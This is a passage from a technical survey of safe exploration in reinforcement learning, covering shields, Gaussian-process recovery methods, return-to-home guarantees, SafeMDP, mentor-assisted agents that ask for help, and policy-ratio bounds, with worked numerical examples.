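In a third environment, an aircraft has to keep its distance from another that changes altitude at random. The final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% limit, and the shield was still relying mostly on its fallback. The agent had found an imperfect route early and collected data there. The data narrowed the intervals, so the route looked safer than alternatives with less data, and the shield kept the agent on it. The robot in corridor A is stuck for the same reason.

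The choice of estimate also mattered. One version used Hoeffding intervals with an overall confidence of 90%, divided among all the transitions. With 1,000 transitions, narrowing an action's intervals to 5 percentage points on either side would take 1,981 trials of that action. In the experiments, these intervals sometimes stayed too wide for any action to meet the limit. The default version starts with an interval that counts as 5 to 10 imaginary observations and narrows it as real ones arrive. It needs less data but has no statistical guarantee. A third version used the smoothed frequency from the earlier table. In a grid world with a predator in the middle, its agent hardly left the area around the start, probably because the smoothing makes an untried action with two possible outcomes look 50% likely to fail.

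More frequent updates did not reliably help. When the program rebuilt the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000, the share of unsafe episodes in the aircraft environment rose from 7.0% to 12.9%. In the gravity environment, that share fell from 8.2% to zero, but the average reward also fell, from 12.92 to −2.32. Each new shield changes which actions are available, and in three environments the agent's reward dropped after an update and stayed lower until its policy adapted.

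### Using a backup controller to collect data

The deadlock is as strict as it is because each action needs its own trials. A model that generalises can use trials of similar actions in similar states. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) use Gaussian processes for this purpose. A Gaussian process predicts the value at a new point from the values at nearby points, and its uncertainty grows with the distance from the data. With one noise-free observation at distance d, and their choice of kernel, the standard deviation of the prediction is

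α √( 1 − exp(−d²/l²) )

where α is the standard deviation without any data and l is a length scale, which sets how far an observation carries. At half a length scale from the observation, the uncertainty is 47% of its maximum. It is 80% at one length scale and 99% at two. Unlike the fixed threshold θ in PI-SRL, the length scale is learned from the data, separately for each variable.

The shield checks whether the agent could still get back to safety after the learner's next action. It predicts the state after that action, then the states that would follow if the backup controller took over for several steps. Each prediction is an ellipsoid, a region that should contain the state with a chosen high probability. All the ellipsoids have to stay within the safety limits, and the last has to lie inside an invariant set, a region the system never leaves under the backup controller. If the check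 fails, the backup controller acts. This is usually what happens in an unfamiliar state, because the ellipsoids are large and unlikely to fit. Hans and colleagues used the same sequence of one new action followed by the backup policy, but their turbine had no randomness.

The agent collects data both when the shield lets the learner act and when the backup controller acts instead. More data shrinks the ellipsoids, so the shield can allow actions slightly further from those the agent has already taken. The learner trains mostly on simulated runs in the model, where unsafe actions do no damage, and starts these runs more often from states it has rarely visited.

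The method requires the designer to supply a backup controller, an invariant set for that controller, the amount of sensor noise, and limits on outside disturbances in advance. The system has to start inside the invariant set. Like SOOPER, the method assumes that small changes in state or action have limited effects.

By the end of training, the shielded agent had no violations in any of ten simulated environments, with five training runs in each. In seven of them, it earned the highest average reward among the methods that also had no violations. Some violations occurred early in training because the models' uncertainty was not yet well calibrated. The guarantee assumes good calibration, so it does not cover early training, when the agent has the least data. For example, a length scale estimated from very few observations could easily be too long, which would make the ellipsoids too small.

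The hardest test was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables. The permitted risk was 0.0001 per step, which adds up to 10% over an episode of 1,000 steps. The shield overrode the learner at every step. The robot never fell and earned a reward of 1,000, the full bonus for staying upright, but nothing for moving forward. Goodall and Belardinelli had derived the backup controller from the simulator's own dynamics near the balanced position, and the invariant set was too small for the shield to allow any of the learner's actions. They suggest that backup controllers able to stabilise the robot over a larger region, perhaps learned ones, may be essential for such systems.

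## Entering unknown states: returning, generalising and asking for help

The Hopper robot gave up all progress to stay safe. An agent that avoids unknown states likewise gives up whatever it could gain there, while an agent that enters them may come to harm. Without further assumptions, no rule for choosing actions can avoid both the lost gains and the risk of harm.

Suppose two buildings differ only in a corridor that the robot has never entered. In the first building, the corridor is a shortcut worth 1 point, and in the second, it ends in a drop that loses 100. The robot observes the same things in both buildings until it goes in, so under any rule it enters with the same probability p in both. On average, it forgoes 1 − p points in the first building and loses 100p in the second. The larger of these two losses is smallest at p = 1/101, where both are about 0.99, barely below the maximum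 loss of 1 from never entering. A prior would give the robot a reason to prefer one choice, but that choice would be wrong in one of the buildings.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) proves a general version. In each of T rounds, its agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy does well on familiar inputs, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

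Suppose every input lies at distance T from the familiar ones. Committing always earns 1 in a good environment and always earns 1 − LT in a bad one, and the agent cannot tell which it is in by abstaining. With L = 1 and T = 100, a single commitment in the bad environment loses 99 points, while abstaining throughout the good one forgoes 100. If the two environments are equally likely, the agent's expected shortfall is at least 49.5 whatever it does, and this minimum grows linearly with T.

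### An agent that tries everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) work out what would happen to an agent that accepted the danger and explored until it had nothing left to learn. They study strongly asymptotically optimal agents. In every environment that a computer program could simulate, such an agent's expected return approaches the best return available from its current position. This is a weak requirement, because an agent stuck in a pit with no exit also meets it. Inq, described in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), is one such agent, and it explores more when it expects to learn more.

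Cohen and colleagues prove that for any event, including the agent's own destruction, such an agent will, with probability 1, either cause the event or lose every recognisable opportunity to do so. They call an agent that can no longer destroy itself "incapacitated", since in the real world it would have lost most of its other abilities too. The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever.

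The proof uses the fact that the agent has to do well in every computable environment. Suppose it stopped trying some plan after a finite number of attempts. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after one more attempt. Without that attempt, the agent would not be optimal there, which contradicts the definition. It must therefore keep trying every plan forever, including those that might destroy it. If a plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is under 0.7%.

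The theorem concerns the long run, so the disaster could take arbitrarily long to arrive. It also covers only agents that must succeed in every computable environment. A Bayesian agent that maximises its expected return can decide to stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable. In their example, one action always earns 0.5 per step. A second action earns nothing at first, and either starts earning 1 per step at some unknown time or never earns anything. At the start, trying the second action is worth 0.59, on a scale where earning 0.5 forever is worth 0.5. After a failed attempt at step 100, the probability that the second action will ever earn anything is below 1%, and another attempt is worth less than 0.46. The agent therefore keeps taking the first action and never learns whether the second would have earned twice as much per step.

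### Being able to return

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids these dangers by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from any mistake. Researchers call such an environment ergodic, although definitions vary. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that breaks the assumption. A delivery robot can take a direct route that earns 90 points, with a 1% chance per trip that somebody in a crowd destroys it, or a safe route that earns 80. For a single trip, the direct route has the higher expected score, at 89 points. But a destroyed robot makes no more deliveries, so the safe route has the higher expected total over 23 or more trips.

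Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, drop the assumption and instead require the agent to keep a way home open. The agent leaves a home state s₀ under an exploration policy π_o, and at a random time T an operator recalls it. The exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy π_r such that

E_β [ P(the agent gets from s_T back to s₀ under π_r) ] ≥ δ

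Here s_T is the agent's state when it is recalled. The expectation averages over both random outcomes and the agent's belief β about how the environment works. With δ = 0.98, the agent accepts a 2% chance of not getting back.

The return policy has to work even though the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. Suppose the way home is either left or right and the wrong turn is a trap. A return policy exists in both cases, but an agent that doesn't know which case it is in has only an even chance of getting home. Hans and colleagues graded states, whereas this definition applies to policies, because an action may be acceptable once but not repeatedly.

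Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by encoding 3SAT, a standard logic problem, as a route home with many stages. Each stage has three passages, each open only if a certain statement is true, and the same statement can control passages in different stages. The agent could get home only if some combination of true and false statements opens at least one passage in every stage. These links between distant places make the problem hard, but exploration needs them because they let an agent learn about a place before it goes there.

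Replacing the belief with a single model that uses the average transition probabilities can make a dangerous trip look safe. Suppose the only way home is a passage that is open with probability 0.8, and the robot can try it any number of times. In the average model, every attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, so the robot is certain to get through eventually. In reality, a closed passage stays closed, so the chance of getting home is 0.8.

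Moldovan and Abbeel keep the average model but subtract a penalty for uncertainty. With p̄ for the average transition probabilities, the correction added to the value of each step is

σ(s, a) = Σ_s′ E_β[ min(0, P(s′|s, a) − p̄(s′|s, a)) ]

They prove that the corrected model never overestimates the chance of returning. For the passage, the correction is −2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.32 per attempt. The estimated chance v of getting home then satisfies

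v = 0.8 + 0.2v − 0.32

which gives v = 0.6. The robot treats a 20% risk as 40%, the same factor of two by which the method overestimated the risk in one of their grid worlds. After each step, the agent first computes the best return policy and then the exploration policy with the highest bonus for new information among those that pass the corrected test.

They tested this on a simulated rover in a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using height data from orbit. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it could not leave. It could also measure heights from a distance, but less accurately the further away they were. The table shows how much the rover learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured as the fall in the entropy of its height map.

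| Required chance of return | Fall in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied the 0.98 limit to the uncorrected average model did just as badly. Caution therefore helped exploration here, although the rover that learned most was allowed a 30% chance of not returning.

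Recoverability differs from harm-based risk because a robot that knocks somebody over and then drives home has still satisfied the constraint. The method also relies on the agent's beliefs about places it cannot observe. The rover had an orbital map and could look ahead, but the corridor robot has no information about whether it could get back out of corridor C.

### Learning about a state from its neighbours

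An agent that can measure a state's safety only by visiting it has to infer the safety of unvisited states from nearby measurements. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents SafeMDP, an algorithm for this situation. Each state has an unknown safety value, and the agent must avoid states whose value is below a limit h. The agent knows where each action leads and starts in a set of states known to be safe. SafeMDP models the safety values with a Gaussian process, which gives a lower and an upper bound for every state, and assumes that the values change by at most L per unit of distance between states.

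As before, dividing the safety margin by L gives the radius within which the agent can treat states as safe. If the lower bound is 0.6 above the limit and L is 0.2, this radius is 3. SafeMDP adds two conditions to this distance rule. The agent must be able to reach the new state in one move from its current safe set, and it must be able to return to that set through states that also meet the limit. SafeMDP would therefore exclude a ledge 2 units away if the agent could not climb back up from it, even though the ledge passes the distance test.

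The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. It finds all the states that meet the limit according to the distance rule, and keeps those that the agent can reach and return from.
2. Among the states it keeps, it looks for expanders, where a measurement as high as the upper bound would add new states to the safe region.
3. It sends the agent to the most uncertain expander by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and updates the bounds.

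In the example, the guaranteed margin falls to zero at a distance of 3. If the agent measures a margin of at least 0.4 there, it can extend the region by another 2 units, while a margin of only 0.05 lets it extend the region by 0.25 units. The agent avoids the shield deadlock because measurements in one state count as evidence about others.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the permitted probability of a mistake, the agent never visits an unsafe state. They also prove that after a finite number of measurements it has found every state it could safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. Besides the known transitions, the safe start and the limit L, the proof requires that the safety values have the smoothness assumed in the Gaussian process model and that measurement errors are bounded. Because the agent can reach new states only through other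 safe ones, a safe area surrounded by unsafe states stays unknown.

In a simulated test on part of the same Martian terrain, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without an unsafe action. A version without the return requirement soon got stuck, and one without the safety limit drove into a crater. A version without expanders was safe but covered only a small part of the area.

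The settings in this test were much less cautious than those in the proof. The bounds lie √β standard deviations from the mean, and the proof requires

β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t log³(t/δ)

where B limits how rough the safety function can be and γ_t measures how much t observations can reveal about it. Even with B = 0 and γ_t = 1, this puts the bounds about 211 standard deviations from the mean after 10 measurements if δ is 5%. The experiment used β = 2, or 1.4 standard deviations. If the model is right, that leaves roughly an 8% chance that the true value in any one state is below its lower bound. Turchetta and colleagues chose this setting to aim for safety in each iteration separately, not over the whole run, and they note that Moldovan and Abbeel did the same. They also had to tune the model's parameters to get both safety and useful exploration.

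Liaw and Plaut use smoothness to limit the size of mistakes rather than prevent them. Their algorithm commits only within a trusted distance of familiar inputs, and only where the evidence has not shown that committing is harmful. Committing earns a positive reward on fully familiar inputs, and that reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, so committing elsewhere loses less than L times the distance. With L = 0.2 and a trusted distance of 10, no mistake loses more than 2 points. If the inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, the average shortfall per round tends to zero as the number of rounds grows. However, the shortfall can grow exponentially with the number of input variables, and the agent must always be able to abstain safely, which a helicopter in the air cannot do.

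None of this would help the robot in corridor C, where the drop is abrupt, unless it could measure something that changes gradually before the edge.

### A pessimist with a mentor

A mentor can give the agent information about an unknown state that it could otherwise get only by taking the risk itself. PI-SRL's backup policy already served this purpose, but without a proof that the agent would need less help over time or stay safe once it acted alone. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proves both properties for an idealised agent with unlimited computing power.

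The agent starts with a prior over a large set of models of the world and updates it by Bayes' rule. It keeps models, from most to least probable, until their total probability exceeds a fraction β. It then chooses the policy with the best expected return under the worst model it has kept. Suppose four models have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and only the last has a drop in corridor C. With β = 0.8, the agent keeps the first two models and may enter the corridor, but with β = 0.97 it keeps all four and so plans for the drop.

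An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so it sometimes lets the mentor choose the action. To decide when, it randomly draws a world model and a mentor model from its beliefs and computes the value of following that mentor in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run, the agent's own policy does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring falls to zero.

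Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let μ_E be a model that matches the real world exactly until an event E occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Let w(μ_E) be its prior probability. The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / w(μ_E)

The proof uses the impossibility argument. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish μ_E from the true environment, so evidence never makes μ_E less probable relative to it. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps μ_E among its models and assigns no value to any action that would cause E. Nobody has to describe E to the agent or even know that E is possible.

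The guarantee requires extreme pessimism. If w(μ_E) is one in a million, a 1% limit on the probability requires β = 0.99999999. Letting the mentor make all the decisions for a long initial period would raise the weight of μ_E by ruling out other models. The theorem also assumes that the agent's set of models includes the real world and every μ_E of the relevant complexity, and that real rewards never fall to zero. No known method can compute the agent's policy except for very simple sets of models.

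Like the robot that avoids gold as well as lava, the agent would stay out of harmless corridor B until the mentor went in. It can still do better than the mentor by choosing well among the actions the mentor takes. In Cohen and Hutter's example, a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and another that earns 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses the better action more than half the time.

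### Avoiding catastrophe with few questions

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, derive how many questions an agent has to ask, which a proof about the infinite future does not show. In their model, the reward for each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that step, and the product of these rewards over T steps is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent's regret is the mentor's overall probability minus its own. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

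They first show that occasional questions are not enough in general. If the agent asks questions in a share of steps that falls to zero as T grows, the worst-case regret approaches 1, even with a perfectly safe mentor. Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one doesn't help the agent choose in other sections. The wrong action causes a catastrophe once in 40,000 steps on average. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

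Two assumptions make success possible. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough for an agent to learn when mistakes are harmless. The other is what Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. With π_m(x) for the mentor's action in situation x and μ for the chance of avoiding catastrophe,

|μ(x, π_m(x)) − μ(x, π_m(x′))| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

The mentor's answer in one situation is thus nearly as good in a similar one, and the possible loss grows with the distance between the two situations.

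The algorithm keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. At each step, one of these policies proposes an action, and the agent finds the nearest past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too far from the current one, the agent asks for help. It also occasionally asks at random in familiar situations to correct the weights. Under the two assumptions, both the regret and the share of steps in which the agent asks for help tend to zero as T grows.

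This is essentially PI-SRL's distance threshold, except that the action must match as well as the state. The trigger is based on ignorance, since the agent never estimates the probability of harm, and the theorem gives it the kind of justification that PI-SRL lacked. This works because the local generalisation assumption links distance to harm.

Plaut and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to an agent that also has to earn reward, in an environment where actions can have permanent effects and nobody resets the agent. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state. An agent that ends up in Hell while the mentor would have reached Heaven therefore gets no credit for making the best of it. With n state variables, and leaving out constants and logarithms, both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than

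T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The table turns this term into a share of all steps. The constants could make the true number of questions higher or lower.

| State variables | Share of 1 million steps | Share of 1 trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 6.3% |
| 12, as in the helicopter task | 59% | 35% |

The agent eventually becomes self-sufficient, but with 12 variables, the proof still allows it to ask for help on a third of its steps after a trillion steps. Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as only barely sublinear when there are many variables, and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that giving the agent recorded data at the start could considerably reduce how often it asks for help. The agent also has to observe the full state and measure distances perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. The detectors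 tested on the lunar lander were far from perfect.

### When the mentor is wrong

All these guarantees are relative to the mentor. Suppose a mentor causes a catastrophe once in 10,000 steps on average and the task takes 10,000 steps. The mentor has a 37% chance of completing it safely, so an agent with a regret of 0.01 may have only a 36% chance. If the mentor is almost certain to fail eventually, low regret doesn't make the agent safe. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists.

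Their proofs also assume a mentor who always gives the same answer in the same situation. If a tired operator gave one wrong answer, the agent would store it and treat the wrong action as familiar in nearby situations. It might then take that action without asking, so one mistake could lead to several dangerous actions.

Cohen and Hutter's theorem explicitly excludes events that happen while the mentor is choosing actions. If the mentor causes E and the rewards continue, the agent learns that μ_E was wrong and loses this reason for avoiding E. A model in which only the second occurrence of E ends all reward would still fit the evidence, but it is more complicated and would probably have a lower prior, so the protection would be weaker.

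An agent can ask its mentor to choose an action or to approve one it has already chosen. Cohen, Catt and Hutter think that approval interferes less with the agent and is better if the mentor can recognise every danger. In a complex environment, however, they expect mentors to miss some dangerous sequences of actions that they would never have chosen themselves. For example, a surgeon who operates safely may still miss the danger in an unusual plan proposed by a machine. Their agent, Mentee, therefore lets the mentor choose whenever it explores, and it does so more often when it expects to learn more.

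### Staying close to a safe policy

If a safe policy already exists, an agent can limit how far its own policy departs from it, without a mentor on call. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, require the new policy to satisfy

π_new(a|s) / π_safe(a|s) ≤ α

for every action in every state. If the safe policy breaks a safety rule in at most a fraction ε of episodes, and each episode has T steps, the new policy breaks it in at most

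ε · α^T

of them. Each action is at most α times as likely as before, so any sequence of T actions and its consequences is at most α^T times as likely. Adding up all the sequences that break the rule gives the bound. The agent doesn't need to know which states are dangerous or how its environment works, but the environment and the distribution of starting states must stay the same.

The value of ε comes from trial runs of the safe policy. If 1,000 episodes pass without a violation, ε is at most 0.003 with 95% confidence. The table shows the resulting bound for the new policy.

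| α | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0081 | No guarantee |
| 1.1 | 0.0078 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

Cloete and colleagues acknowledge that the bound becomes useless in long episodes, and recommend the method mainly for short ones. To enforce the limit, they replace the policy the agent would otherwise use with the closest one that satisfies it. They do this at every step, including during training, so the bound also covers exploration.

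The limit is restrictive for policies that, like theirs, add Gaussian noise to an average action. If the new policy's average action differs from the safe policy's, the new policy has to be less random, because otherwise the ratio would grow without bound for extreme actions. For a single control with α = 1.01, the average action can move by only about 1% of the safe policy's standard deviation.

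When the agent chooses between corridors, the ratio applies to the probability of entering each one. If the safe policy enters corridor B on 1% of visits to the junction, a new policy with α = 1.1 may enter it on up to 1.1%. If the safe policy never enters B, the new one can't either, even if B is harmless.
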